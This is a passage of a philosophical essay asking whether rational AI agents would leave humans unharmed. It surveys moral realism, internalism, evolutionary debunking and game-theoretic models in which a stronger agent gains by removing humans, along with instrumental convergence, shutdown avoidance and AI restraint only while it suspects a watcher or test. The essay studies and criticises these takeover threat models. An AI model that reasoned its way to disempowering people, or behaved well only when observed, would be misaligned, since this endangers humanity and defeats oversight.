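4. An agent that values anything must therefore value its own humanity.
5. Reasons are public, so an agent that treats its own humanity as a source of reasons must treat everyone's that way.

Conclusion: any reflective agent that values anything must value the humanity of others.

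"Humanity" here means the capacity for reflective choice, so a machine could have it and would have to respect it in us. A critic might object that an agent need not value its own humanity. I need oxygen to enjoy a concert, but I can enjoy the concert without valuing oxygen for its own sake.

The argument protects other people only if reasons are public. Otherwise, it shows only that I must value my humanity and you must value yours. Korsgaard recognises this, and she criticises a similar argument by the philosopher Alan Gewirth for treating reasons as private. She defends the claim that reasons are public by comparing them to language. Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that there can't be a language that only one person could ever understand, and Korsgaard thinks the same is true of reasons. She argues that if I am hurting you and you shout at me to stop, I can't hear your words as mere noise,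 because I understand that you are giving me a reason.

An indifferent agent could admit that it understands your reason but deny that it shares it. For example, a codebreaker who reads an enemy general's orders knows why the enemy's troops have a reason to advance, but this doesn't give her a reason to help them.

### The point of view of the universe

Sidgwick started from prudence, observing that a sensible person does not ignore a pain merely because it will come next year. He thought that, in the same way, one person's good matters no more than another's from what he called the point of view of the universe, and that a rational being should aim at the good of all. The philosophers Peter Singer and Derek Parfit later developed this line of thought. Parfit held that if an action would put someone in agony, that is a reason against it, whoever the victim is.

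*Thinking How to Live with Each Other* (Gibbard, 2007) describes a case that shows how much impartiality can demand. Two canoes have capsized, and a father on the bank can save either his own daughter or two children of strangers. From an impartial point of view, two lives seem to outweigh one, yet few people would call the father irrational for saving his daughter.

An agent can accept that its own good matters no more than anyone else's from the point of view of the universe, yet not act from that point of view. Sidgwick, who saw this difficulty, thought the distinction between one person and another was fundamental, and he never found an argument proving that a consistent egoist is irrational. He also insisted, as a review in the London Review of Books notes, that moral knowledge rests ultimately on intuition. His account is therefore little help with an agent that lacks the intuition.

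Impartiality also doesn't determine what an agent should value. An agent that wanted as much suffering as possible would be impartial if it gave its own suffering the same weight as everyone else's. To find fault with it, we need the further claim that suffering is bad, which Parfit took to be an objective truth about reasons. According to the essay collection *Does Anything Really Matter?* (2016), he argued that nothing would matter if there were no such truths.

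### An ideally coherent Caligula

Gibbard thinks an agent could have terrible aims without making any mistake that more knowledge or better logic would correct. He credits the point to the philosopher G. E. Moore. Two people could agree on every fact of science and still disagree about whether pleasure is the only thing worth wanting for its own sake. The one who is wrong might have all the facts, understand the concepts and reason perfectly well.

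His best-known example is an ideally coherent version of the Roman emperor Caligula, who wants only to make others suffer. This Caligula is not deluded or impulsive, as the real emperor may have been. He knows exactly what torture is like for his victims, makes accurate predictions, and has no conflicting aims.

Consistency does constrain an agent's preferences. Suppose someone forces you to play Russian roulette with a six-chambered revolver, but lets you pay to have one bullet removed first. Most people would pay less if the gun held four bullets than if it held only one, but Gibbard argues that they should pay more.

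Removing one bullet of four raises your chance of survival from 2/6 to 3/6. A two-stage game offers the same chances. You first face three bullets, which you can't pay to remove, and you survive half the time. If you survive, you face two bullets and can pay to remove both. Your chance of surviving the whole game is 1/2 × 4/6 = 2/6 if you don't pay and 1/2 × 1 = 3/6 if you do. Money is no use to you if you die, so you should pay as much to remove one bullet of four as you would to remove the only two bullets in a gun. That is surely more than you would pay to remove the only bullet in a gun.

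Some decision theorists dispute the principles behind this argument, but if it is sound, reasoning can overturn a strong intuition about risk. An agent who satisfies these principles will act as if maximising expected value on some scale, but they don't determine what the scale measures. Caligula could give the right answers about the revolver and still prefer outcomes that contain more pain.

On Gibbard's account, thinking an act wrong means, roughly, thinking that others should resent it and that whoever did it should feel guilty. So we can still condemn Caligula for torture without supposing that he made an error of logic.

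The philosopher Sharon Street goes further and accepts that Caligula would have conclusive reasons to torture people. As Guardo explains in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, Street holds that a consideration is a reason for an agent if the judgement that it is one survives scrutiny from the standpoint of the agent's other judgements about reasons. Korsgaard's view is related, but she believes that some moral judgements would survive scrutiny from every possible standpoint. Street thinks that people have similar reasons because they share a human nature, which Caligula does not share.

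Many philosophers find this conclusion so repugnant that they reject the theory. Street answers that our intuitions are based on human tyrants, who nearly always have other values that count against their cruelty. A being with no such values would be extremely alien, and we should be less sure what it had reason to do. She takes a similar approach to Parfit's man who doesn't care about future Tuesdays. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, a 2009 blog post, gives a different reading of the case but repeats her observation that if the man's indifference lifted at midnight, he would be in conflict with himself, plotting on Monday to make his Tuesday self suffer.

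Street's defence weakens the hope that evolved machines will be harmless, because she makes Caligula easier to accept by imagining him as less human. An artificial agent might well be just as alien.

### Five links, any of which could break

Gibbard and Street may be wrong, and Caligula may be violating a requirement of reason. Even then, a guarantee of harmlessness would depend on five linked claims.

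1. There are moral truths that hold for every rational agent, whatever it wants.
2. Any agent as rational as a human being will find them.
3. Finding them gives the agent a motive to act on them.
4. That motive outweighs all its other motives.
5. The truths forbid harming humanity.

Conclusion: any agent as rational as a human being will refrain from harming humanity.

An agent could reason as well as we do and still harm people. There may be no moral truths for it to discover, or they may be so hard to find that it misses them. If it does find them, knowing that murder is wrong may not motivate it, any more than knowing that Lima is in Peru would. Or the motive may be too weak, as with a smoker who sincerely wants to quit but lights another cigarette. Moral truths might also permit harming people, in which case the agent could do so with a clear conscience.

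Someone who finds every link plausible should therefore still be unsure of the conclusion. If they are 90% confident in each link, given that the earlier ones hold, they should be only about 59% confident that all five hold (0.9<sup>5</sup>).

### Would a clever agent find moral truths?

Moral realists believe that there are objective moral truths, and some of them think a superintelligence would discover these truths much as it would discover mathematical ones. They argue that a machine capable of taking over the world would surely know calculus, and would know that there can be no married bachelors. It could learn such things by reasoning alone, so it is hard to see why it would never realise that agony is bad and that paperclips aren't worth pursuing. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has made the related point that a paperclip maximiser would supposedly master moral philosophy in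 order to deceive people, yet never use what it had learned to question its own goal. He accepts that this is possible but denies that it is trivial.

The comparison with mathematics has a weakness. Gibbard points out that arithmetic has practical uses, such as counting the pebbles in a basket, which explains why evolved creatures are good at it. He sees no similar explanation for an ability to detect moral truths. Reasoning can remove contradictions from an agent's moral beliefs, but many consistent sets of moral beliefs may be possible, most of them false. An agent that started far from the truth might reason its way to the nearest consistent set and stay there. So moral truths could exist without every intelligent agent finding them.

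Chalmers suggested in 2010 that if Kant was right, more rational machines would have better values. He applied this idea to machines that design ever more intelligent successors. If greater intelligence also brings greater rationality, the machines' values would improve as their intelligence grew, in a "morality explosion", and the resulting machines would presumably be benign.

Chalmers doubted several steps in this argument. A system might be intelligent without being rational. Kant may have meant a kind of rationality that already includes morality, which a highly intelligent machine might lack. And intelligence could influence an agent's values without improving them. Chalmers leaned towards Hume's view but was not certain. He thought a system could certainly keep its goals separate from its reasoning, at least if it was a limited one, but he did not find it obvious that all AIs would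 work this way, or that humans do.

He also noticed that Kant's view creates a problem for developers. If reasoning can change values, a sufficiently intelligent machine may reject its predecessors' values as irrational, including values that people chose for their own protection.

An essay on the Oxford University Press blog (2015) argues that even if reason leads agents to the same values, this applies only to rational agents with conscious goals, plans and values. A machine might be extremely efficient at getting certain results from its surroundings without being such an agent.

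### Does moral judgement have to motivate?

In a paper that Dung discusses, Häggström argues that a superintelligence would have to be moral if objective moral truths exist, they can be known, and moral internalism is true. On a strong version of internalism, anyone who sincerely judges that they morally ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. A superintelligence would then know what morality requires and therefore be motivated to comply.

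Dung reports that in a large 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, but only 41% favoured internalism and 45% favoured the opposite view. If opinions on realism and internalism were independent, about 27% would hold both views. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true figure is probably lower.

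Many internalists hold weaker versions of the view. Some say that moral judgements motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither. Others say that competing motives can outweigh the moral one, so an agent might feel some reluctance to kill but do it anyway.

Dung grants strong internalism for the sake of argument and shows that it offers no protection. Strong internalists allow that an expert in ethics could feel no pull towards doing what is right. They say that such an expert isn't making sincere moral judgements, and perhaps uses "wrong" only to mean what other people call wrong. A machine could likewise say that killing is wrong and then kill everyone to make paperclips, and strong internalism would imply only that the statement was insincere.

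Under strong internalism, anyone who knows a moral truth is motivated to act on it. This makes it less certain that a rational agent would gain moral knowledge, because an agent that can recite every moral argument may still lack the kind of knowledge that guarantees a motive. Developers could not establish that it had this knowledge by giving it an ethics exam.

The philosopher Peter Railton, whose work Dung also discusses, makes a more modest argument. He suggests that an agent's ability to respond to evidence and its ability to respond to ethical considerations may develop from a common source, so removing the ethical ability might seriously damage the ability to respond to evidence. This would make amoral superintelligence unlikely, though still possible. Part of Railton's evidence comes from the cognitive deficits of psychopaths.

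### Psychopaths as a test case

Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose signs include shallow emotions, a lack of remorse and a tendency to exploit others. If psychopaths sincerely judge that harming people is wrong and feel no motive to refrain, strong internalism is false, but they are not a counterexample if they don't really understand moral wrongs. Psychologists have found evidence for both descriptions.

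In a small 1995 study, James Blair asked offenders about moral wrongs, such as hitting someone, and breaches of convention, such as talking in class. Most people, including young children, say that hitting would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but that talking would then be fine. The psychopaths in Blair's study mostly didn't draw this distinction, and they mentioned the victim's welfare less often in their explanations. Oddly, they tended to treat the breaches of convention as seriously as the moral wrongs. Blair suggested that they may have wanted to show they had reformed.

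Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl tried to remove that incentive in a study of more than a hundred prisoners, published in 2012. They gave the prisoners a list of acts and told them how many of the acts most people considered morally wrong, so that nobody could look good by condemning everything. Prisoners with higher overall psychopathy scores did no worse at sorting the acts, although some component traits, including emotional deficits, were associated with poorer performance. Maaike Cima and colleagues had found in 2010 that psychopathic offenders judged moral dilemmas much as other people did, and concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care. A 2018 meta-analysis by Julia Marshall and colleagues found that psychopathic traits were only weakly related to unusual moral judgements.

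The later findings make it harder to say that psychopaths can't tell right from wrong, but they don't refute internalism. An internalist can always reply that the prisoners studied were repeating other people's standards when they said what was right or wrong. Rationalists can also reply that many psychopaths neglect their own future interests, so their reasoning may be defective in general. That may be true of many psychopaths, but the harmlessness claim covers any agent as rational as a human being, and some people with little conscience plan their lives competently. Such people can harm others whether they lack moral understanding or only moral motivation.

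### Morality might permit harm to humans

If an agent finds the moral truth and always acts on it, people's safety depends on what that truth is. An impartial ethics that counts the well-being of every sentient being might favour replacing humans. If the energy that sustains one person could run 100 digital minds, each as happy as that person, simply adding up well-being would give the digital minds a total 100 times as large.

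Chalmers notes that one can argue it would be objectively good for nonhuman systems to replace humans altogether, at least if a life's value depends on its intelligence and complexity. He also thinks that if a powerful AI valued humans only as one kind of conscious or intelligent life among others, our chances of survival would be unclear at best.

Kant's ethics gives individuals more protection, because it forbids treating a person merely as a means to a greater total good. It still allows force in self-defence. If artificial agents can be persons, Deutsch may be right that enslaved ones would be entitled to rebel, and a rebellion could kill a great many people.

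Some realists accept these implications and say that if it were objectively good for humanity to die, then humanity ought to die, and we should not fear an agent that knew this. This position is consistent, but those who hold it can no longer claim that rational agents will leave people unharmed.

### The Darwinian dilemma

Evolution gives a further reason to doubt that rational agents will find objective moral truths. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street, 2006) starts from the claim that natural selection has enormously influenced what humans value. Moral realists believe that some truths about value don't depend on anyone's attitudes. Street asks them how natural selection's influence on our values is related to these truths.

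Realists might answer that natural selection shaped our values independently of the moral truth. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which would get us there only by luck. In that case, most of our values are probably wrong.

Realists might instead say that selection favoured ancestors who could detect moral truths. Parfit suggested that selection may have given humans the ability to respond to reasons, much as it made cheetahs fast. Street replies with a simpler explanation. People who felt they ought to look after their children did so, and more of those children survived. This would have happened whether or not the feeling matched an independent moral truth. She concludes that realists face a choice between extreme scepticism and bad science, and should give up realism.

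Realists have several replies. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that they can accept either answer, depending on whether pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad. If so, evolution led us to roughly the right beliefs by making us enjoy what helps us survive. If not, we are badly mistaken, and scepticism is the right response. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends the idea that our moral attitudes track moral facts against the three main objections to it. According to Katzke, in *Debunking Debunking’s Debunkers*, Katia Vavova holds that Street's argument proves too much, because it works only if it leads to scepticism about everything.

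None of these replies shows that artificial evolution would produce moral insight. If Skarsaune is right, humans were lucky that selection led them to value what was actually good, and agents that evolved under different conditions might not be so lucky. If Artiga is right about humans, someone would still have to show that detecting moral truths helped artificial agents leave copies of themselves. Charles Darwin thought that if people had grown up under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. A rational agent with that history could reason carefully from its values without ever questioning them.

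### What debunking could do to an AI's values

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, ask what would happen if AI systems took arguments like Street's seriously. They illustrate such arguments with a pill that makes people believe baobab trees are native to Australia. If you learned that you had taken the pill, you would no longer be justified in holding the belief, though it might still be true. In a debunking argument, natural selection plays the role of the pill. Global versions target all moral values, while local versions target only some. For example, Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek argue that evolution undermines the justification for our attachment to self-interest but not for universal benevolence, which would help Sidgwick against the egoist.

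Dale and Saad consider how such arguments might change an AI's behaviour, whether or not the arguments are sound. An AI might behave well throughout its training, then encounter a debunking argument after its release and change its values. Keeping the arguments out of its training data probably wouldn't work, because a capable system could find them on the internet or reconstruct them. Training it to respond to good debunking arguments is also risky, because it might correctly learn to give up prejudice against other species, then discard justified beliefs about the importance of friends and family. It might also come to distrust its values because it would know that fallible humans had chosen them.

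They conclude that it is safer for an AI to change its values too little in response to such arguments than too much. Responding correctly wouldn't make an already dangerous AI safe, but a bad response could make almost any powerful system dangerous. On this account, the capacity for moral reflection that rationalists rely on could itself cause harm, and developers need some way to correct its results.

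They propose giving power to a parliament of AIs with different outlooks, which can act only when a large enough share of its members agree. For example, they suggest using three copies of the language model GPT-4, one trained to reason as a utilitarian, one as a believer in strict moral duties and one as a defender of common-sense morality. Researchers would show them fabricated evidence that humans evolved to believe premature death is bad for reasons unconnected to any moral truth. The three would then vote on whether to kill a person in exchange for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person was imaginary, and a single vote against would stop the killing.

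## When does it pay a rational agent to leave others unharmed?

The argument that rational agents would be harmless out of prudence is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, because an agent with almost any final goal may stand to lose too much by fighting. A paperclip maximiser that buys its steel from people has a reason to keep them alive. But prudence guarantees harmlessness only if peace always serves the agent's goals better than force, which depends on what the agent could gain by force.

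### Hobbes and Gauthier

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes imagined people living without a government, each with a reason to attack first, if only because a neighbour might. Hobbes thought that rational people would agree to give up the freedom to attack one another and set up a ruler strong enough to punish anyone who broke the agreement. He also answered a character he called the Fool, who thinks it rational to break a promise whenever he would benefit. Hobbes replied that people who depend on one another for defence will not knowingly keep a cheat among them, and that a cheat cannot count on going undetected.

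Hobbes assumed that people are roughly equal in power, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by trickery or by joining with others. He thought that a being with irresistible power would have a natural right to rule everyone else, and that God's right to rule comes from such power. Hume later imagined rational creatures living among us that were too weak to resist us or to make us feel their resentment. He thought we ought to treat them gently, out of humanity, but that justice would not bind us. We would be in the same position as those creatures if we lived with a much stronger machine.

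In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier hoped to show that rational agents could cooperate without a ruler. The prisoner's dilemma makes this difficult. In this game, two players each choose whether to cooperate or attack. If both cooperate, each scores 3. If both attack, each scores 1. If only one attacks, the attacker scores 5 and the victim scores 0. Attacking is better whatever the other player does, since 5 beats 3 and 1 beats 0, but if both players reason this way, they score 1 each instead of 3.

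Gauthier's solution was to ask what kind of agent gains the most. A conditional cooperator cooperates with anyone it expects to do the same, and attacks anyone else. Suppose conditional cooperators always recognise one another, and spot a cheat with probability *d*. A cheat who meets a conditional cooperator earns 1 if spotted and 5 if not, an average of 5 − 4*d*. A conditional cooperator who meets another earns 3, so cheats earn less if *d* is more than 1/2. Gauthier concluded that rational agents would become conditional cooperators, and that it would then be rational for them to keep their word even when they would gain by breaking it.

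Many philosophers doubt the last step, because it can be useful to have a disposition that sometimes makes us act irrationally. The argument also works only if agents can judge one another's dispositions fairly well, and a machine might understand us much better than we understand it. Gauthier accepted that his moral theory did not protect those who have nothing to offer in return, such as animals.

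### The repeated game

Repeated interaction gives even a player willing to cheat a reason to cooperate. Suppose the same two players meet repeatedly, and one of them cooperates until the other attacks, then attacks in every later round. The other player must weigh the immediate gain from attacking against the later losses. How much those losses matter depends on the *discount factor*, δ, which is a number between 0 and 1 giving the weight of a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. It is low if the player is impatient or if the game will probably end soon.

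A player who always cooperates earns 3 in every round, worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. A player who attacks earns 5 at once and then 1 in every later round, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

For example, cooperation is worth 7.5 and attacking 6.5 when δ = 0.6, but attacking is worth more when δ = 0.4, at about 5.7 compared with 5 for cooperation. Biologists use the same reasoning to study how reciprocity evolves. This reasoning also supports Waser's claim that an agent with enough foresight will see that disregard for others brings retaliation.

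The result depends on the victim being there to retaliate. Now let the stronger player remove the weaker one for good. It earns 5 in the round of the attack and then *A* in every later round, where *A* is what it can earn alone. Peace is at least as good only when

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − *A*).

| What the stronger player earns alone (*A*) | Discount factor needed for peace |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
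| 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1 |

At *A* = 3, the stronger player does as well alone as with a partner, so no later loss offsets its gain from attacking. The discount factor is always below 1, so attacking is now better for the player than peace, however patient it is.

Above that point, an agent that cares more about the future gains more by removing the other player, because it then has the future to itself. If *A* = 4 and δ = 0.5, removal is worth 9 and peace is worth 6, a difference of 3. If δ rises to 0.9, removal is worth 41 and peace 30, a difference of 11.

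Attacks can also fail. Suppose an agent that could earn 4 alone has only an even chance of winning, and earns nothing after a defeat. If it attacks, it can expect to earn 2 in each later round, so peace is the better choice if δ is at least 0.67. If its chance of winning rises to 3/4, its expected earnings rise to 3 and peace is no longer the better choice.

This kind of harmlessness therefore depends on people remaining about as powerful as the agent and useful to it. Both conditions can change while the agent stays just as rational. The agent may acquire better weapons, or people may lose theirs. Someone may invent a robot that does the work the agent needed people for. If people see such a change coming, they have a reason to attack while they can still win, which gives the agent a reason to attack sooner.

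### Why many goals make power useful

Omohundro's chess robot has a reason to avoid being switched off, and so do agents with very different final goals. Bostrom called this pattern *instrumental convergence*. An agent that wants to cure cancer and one that wants to make paperclips can both use money, energy and computing power. People use many of the same resources and may try to stop the agent, so it has some reason to weaken them even if it bears them no ill will.

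Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, examines how much of this follows from instrumental rationality alone. He imagines an agent that has random goals and maximises expected value. He defines power as the range of outcomes, and probabilities of outcomes, that an agent can bring about. If one choice leaves open everything that another does, and more, the agent is more likely to take it. If a choice widens the range in every direction, as extra money roughly does, the agent is almost certain to take it and will accept some risk to get it. Survival usually increases power, because a destroyed agent has no choices left.

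But most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that for such choices, no ranking of situations by power can always predict what a random agent will do. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any single outcome and makes the other nine equally likely. The other lets it make any single outcome three times as likely as each of the rest. An agent that dislikes only one outcome prefers the first option, because the second would leave a 1/12 chance of that outcome. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, because it raises the chance of that outcome from 1/9 to 1/4.

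The instrumental convergence thesis is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney argues that most agents would be tempted to seek such power unless they already expected to do very well without it or stood to lose a lot by trying. In a world of many rivals, where nobody can hope for that much power, the thesis may be little help in predicting what agents will do. This weakens the prudential argument, because the agents that can most easily defeat us are also the ones whose power-seeking is easiest to predict.

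One agent can have more power without another having less. Tarsney describes friends ordering a pizza who would all go along with any suggestion, so each has complete power over the toppings. Conflict arises when agents want different things and will not give way. Tarsney does not claim that real AI systems will have random goals, or that their power would be harmful.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds that a rational agent with random desires would be biased towards leaving less to chance, keeping its present desires and keeping its options open, but he thinks these biases give at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe. Removing humanity might close off options, since the agent would have fewer others to interact with.

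Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often conflate: that power would help agents achieve many different goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it so far that they permanently disempower humanity. Predictions of catastrophe depend on the third. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state can seek power without destroying every rival, perhaps because it gives some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

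These are good reasons to doubt that catastrophe is inevitable, but they don't support the prudential argument. Thorstad leaves the bank alone because of what he values, whereas that argument was supposed to work for an agent that values none of those things.

Thorstad also criticises a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. It shows that if we shuffle an agent's rewards among the possible outcomes, most arrangements tend to reward keeping options open, and hence avoiding shutdown. Suppose a man likes helping an old lady and hates robbing, blackmailing or murdering her. If we shuffled his values among these four acts, three quarters of the arrangements would make a crime his favourite. Thorstad denies that this makes the man lucky to be decent, because his upbringing could not easily have given him those other values. To apply the theorem to real agents, we need to know which goals their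 training or evolution could easily have produced.

Estep (2026), in *Instrumental succession*, argues that nobody has identified a clear mechanism that would create such drives, and that the usual argument for them assumes either existing self-interest or a fixed final goal. He thinks today's language models have neither and instead serve the passing goals of millions of users. But their human controllers protect them, improve them and gather resources for them, so control could still pass gradually to the machines.

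Estep is right that an agent with no lasting goal has no lasting reason to gather power. But the harmlessness claim also covers agents that have lasting goals. Such an agent needs no separate drive for self-preservation, because it can work out by ordinary reasoning that being switched off would end its project.

The pressure to keep one's goals may be weaker than Bostrom supposed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a paper Helena Ward and Jen Semler co-wrote, argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If so, an agent has one less reason to fight people who want to reprogram it, though it would still have a use for their resources.

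### Trade and legal rights

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein make the most detailed case for peace based on self-interest in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). They start from an AI that is about as powerful as we are but has different goals. Its owner may legally delete or reprogram it at any time and has good reason to, so the AI has good reason to disable people first. Their model is again a prisoner's dilemma, with every payoff a thousand times larger. Each side earns 3,000 if they leave each other alone and 1,000 if both attack, while a lone attacker earns 5,000 and its victim earns 0.

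A treaty would not help, because if either side broke it by destroying the other, no court or claimant would be left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue when harmed. An AI could then trade a vaccine design for computing time, and a court could enforce a bargain that small. In their model, each side gains 3 from every exchange. After 1,667 exchanges, each has gained 5,001, more than it could have won by attacking.

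The calculation ignores discounting. Salib and Goldstein say discounting would generally just increase the number of exchanges needed, but that is true only for very patient agents. An endless series of exchanges worth 3 each has a total value of 3/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor per exchange, and this exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. If the two sides trade once a day, each must value a gain a year away at least about 80% as much as the same gain today. Larger or more frequent trades would reduce the patience required.

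Even when trade is worth more than a successful attack, each side should attack if it expects the other to, so trade also requires trust. If trade is worth 5,001, an agent should choose it only if it is at least 99.9% sure that the other side will too, but at 10,000 a little more than a one-in-six chance is enough. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights would also help build this trust, by signalling that people intend to trade.

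The economic principle of comparative advantage suggests that people could have something to sell even to an agent that does everything better. Salib and Goldstein describe a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She does better to pay an accountant $300 for it, because she can earn $500 in that half hour. Similarly, an AI that wanted to discover prime numbers might hire people to look after its computers, so that it could spend all its computing power on primes.

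For this to work, people must not use up whatever the AI is short of. People can work for an AI that lacks computer chips without competing with it for chips, but they would compete for energy with an AI that lacks it. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

Comparative advantage is also limited as an argument because it shows only that hiring the accountant is better than doing the tax return oneself. A much stronger agent might have an option the lawyer lacks, which is to take the accountant's office and install a machine that does her job for less. Comparative advantage does not show that hiring her would be better than that. Horses could still pull carts after engines arrived, yet their numbers fell sharply because their work was no longer worth the cost of keeping them.

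War destroys resources, so even a strong agent has some reason to bargain. Salib and Goldstein consider a war that would destroy 20% of all resources and that either side is equally likely to win. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both prefer any deal that gives each more than 40%. If the AI instead has a 99% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1%, it can expect about 98% from fighting and would refuse any deal that left people more than about 2%. People who depended on such a deal might survive with little freedom, and the AI could demand new terms whenever it grew stronger.

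Salib and Goldstein accept that cooperation fails with an AI that needs nothing from us and could defeat us with almost no loss to itself. They think an AI would have to be extremely powerful to do that, and they would deny AIs the right to copy or improve themselves freely. But legal rights would also let an AI grow rich, and its wealth could help it become that powerful. So legal rights are most useful while people can still enforce the limits that come with them.

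### Uncertainty about who is watching

An agent that could defeat humanity might hold back because it can't be sure that nobody else is watching. It might suspect that its world is a test its developers built, or that a stronger AI or distant civilisation would punish it. Hall points out that an AI with no fixed lifespan would have to hide a crime for ever, which makes this worry more serious.

The more an agent would gain by removing us, the more strongly it must suspect that a watcher exists before peace is its better choice. For the agent above with δ = 0.9, removing people is worth 41 and peace is worth 30. If a watcher would leave an attacker with nothing, attacking is worth 41 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that the watcher exists. Peace is then better only if *p* is more than about 27%. If *A* is only 3, removing people is worth 32, and a chance of just over 6% is enough.

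A more intelligent agent would also be better at telling a test from the real world, and once it was sure it was not being tested, it would no longer have its reason for restraint. We also cannot assume that a hidden watcher would want humans protected. It might want the agent to protect some other species, or to use resources efficiently. Even a watcher that liked humans might be satisfied if the agent preserved a few of them.

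### The low cost of sparing people

The last reply is that a very powerful agent would give up almost nothing by leaving people unharmed. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. An agent that could build throughout the solar system could leave us our planet and our sunlight and keep nearly everything else. Unlike the argument from trade, this argument gets stronger as the agent becomes more powerful.

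However, even a small loss can give an agent a reason not to spare people. Suppose an agent can make 10<sup>20</sup> paperclips, and that sparing eight billion people would mean making a billionth fewer, which is 10<sup>11</sup> clips, or 12.5 per person. An agent that valued each person's safety at 13 clips would spare everyone, but one that valued only clips would spare no one unless it had some other use for us.

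A small share can also be a large amount. If the agent could make 10<sup>30</sup> clips, a billionth of them would be 125 billion clips per person, far more than the agent with a value of 13 would give up. Thorstad describes a related possibility, "rapid swamping", in which an agent can achieve so much of some other goal that this outweighs the harm of disempowering humanity. He doubts that people would build such agents. An agent that cared less and less about each extra clip, or that wanted people to have a fixed share of everything, would not have this problem.

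An agent would also give up the most by sparing people when it has only just become able to defeat them. It may still depend on Earth's land and power stations then, and people may still be able to shut it down or build a rival. By the time it could spare them while giving up little, it might already have removed them. To spare them earlier, it would need to care about them enough to accept a real risk, and prudence alone would not make it care.

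## What the human record shows

Humans reason at human level by definition, and some of them kill other people, so human-level reasoning does not guarantee harmlessness. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimates that homicides killed about 458,000 people in 2021, and some of the killers planned their crimes with great care. If these careful planners count as irrational, then skill at reasoning does not show that an agent is safe.

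Rationality might still make harm less likely. If so, we might expect humans to be gentler than other mammals, and good reasoners to be gentler than poor ones.

### Killing within the species

Gómez, Verdú and colleagues (2016), in *The phylogenetic roots of human lethal violence*, compared humans with 1,024 other mammal species. For each species, they calculated the percentage of recorded deaths caused by members of the same species, including through infanticide, cannibalism and fights between groups. The records covered about four million deaths, according to Engelhaupt (2016) in National Geographic. The researchers did the same for more than 600 human populations, from the Palaeolithic to the present, counting deaths from war, murder, infanticide and execution.

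Closely related species kill their own kind at similar rates. Bats and whales rarely do so, while primates do so fairly often. The researchers could therefore estimate a rate for humans from our place on the family tree. They estimated that humans would cause 2% of all human deaths, compared with an average of 0.3% for killings within a species across mammals. The rate they found in the remains of prehistoric bands and tribes was about the same as the estimate. So early humans killed one another about as often as we would expect from their ancestry, and if their intelligence made them gentler, the effect was too small to see.

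Intelligence doesn't seem to explain why some species kill more than others either. Other meerkats cause over 19% of meerkat deaths, the highest rate in the study, according to *The evolutionary level of human violence* (Why Evolution Is True, 2016). Chimpanzees and bonobos are both clever and closely related, but their rates differ strongly. Social and territorial species had higher rates than solitary and non-territorial ones, which counts against the idea that evolving in groups makes agents gentle.

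Human rates of lethal violence have also changed a great deal. They were above 2% in most historical periods, then fell sharply in modern times. They were also above 2% in chiefdoms, but are below 2% in societies with a state. Gómez and colleagues mention the widely accepted explanation that states reduce violence by reserving the use of force for themselves. People in chiefdoms and states have much the same inborn ability to reason, so that ability cannot explain the difference.

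These figures may miss some killings, because many fatal wounds leave no mark on bone, and battlefield graves may make a period look more violent than it was. The researchers checked for both problems and found the same pattern over time. They also found much more violence in present-day bands and tribes than in prehistoric ones, perhaps because recent deaths are better recorded or because contact with colonial societies made these groups more violent.

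A more basic objection is that a single percentage combines acts as different as a monkey killing an infant and a state invading its neighbour. Majolo, Wakes and Ruta (2026), in *Origins of violence*, separated five kinds of aggression in 100 primate species, including humans. They found that ancestry had a stronger effect on lethal aggression than on mild aggression, and that its effect was greater for the killing of adults. This supports the idea that ancestry affects how often a species kills, but it also means that a species with frequent mild aggression need not kill often. The 2% figure is a prediction from our relatives, whose rates vary widely, and not a measure of instinct.

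### How people treat weaker species

People kill far more animals than they kill other people. National slaughter statistics from the UN Food and Agriculture Organization add up to more than 80 billion land animals for 2023, mostly chickens, or about ten for every person alive. The agency records fish by weight, so there is no official count of them. People have also wiped out whole species. In 2019, an intergovernmental panel on biodiversity reported that human actions had driven at least 680 vertebrate species to extinction since the sixteenth century. European sailors first came across Steller's sea cow, a slow marine mammal heavier than most elephants, in 1741, and hunters had killed the last known ones by 1768.

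Few of the people responsible hated animals. The sailors wanted meat for their voyages, and farmers today want to produce it cheaply. An agent much more powerful than us might likewise want our land or energy without hating us, and we could not resist or punish it. Most people feel some sympathy for animals and harm them anyway, or pay others to do it. An agent that felt no sympathy for us would have even less reason to avoid harming us.

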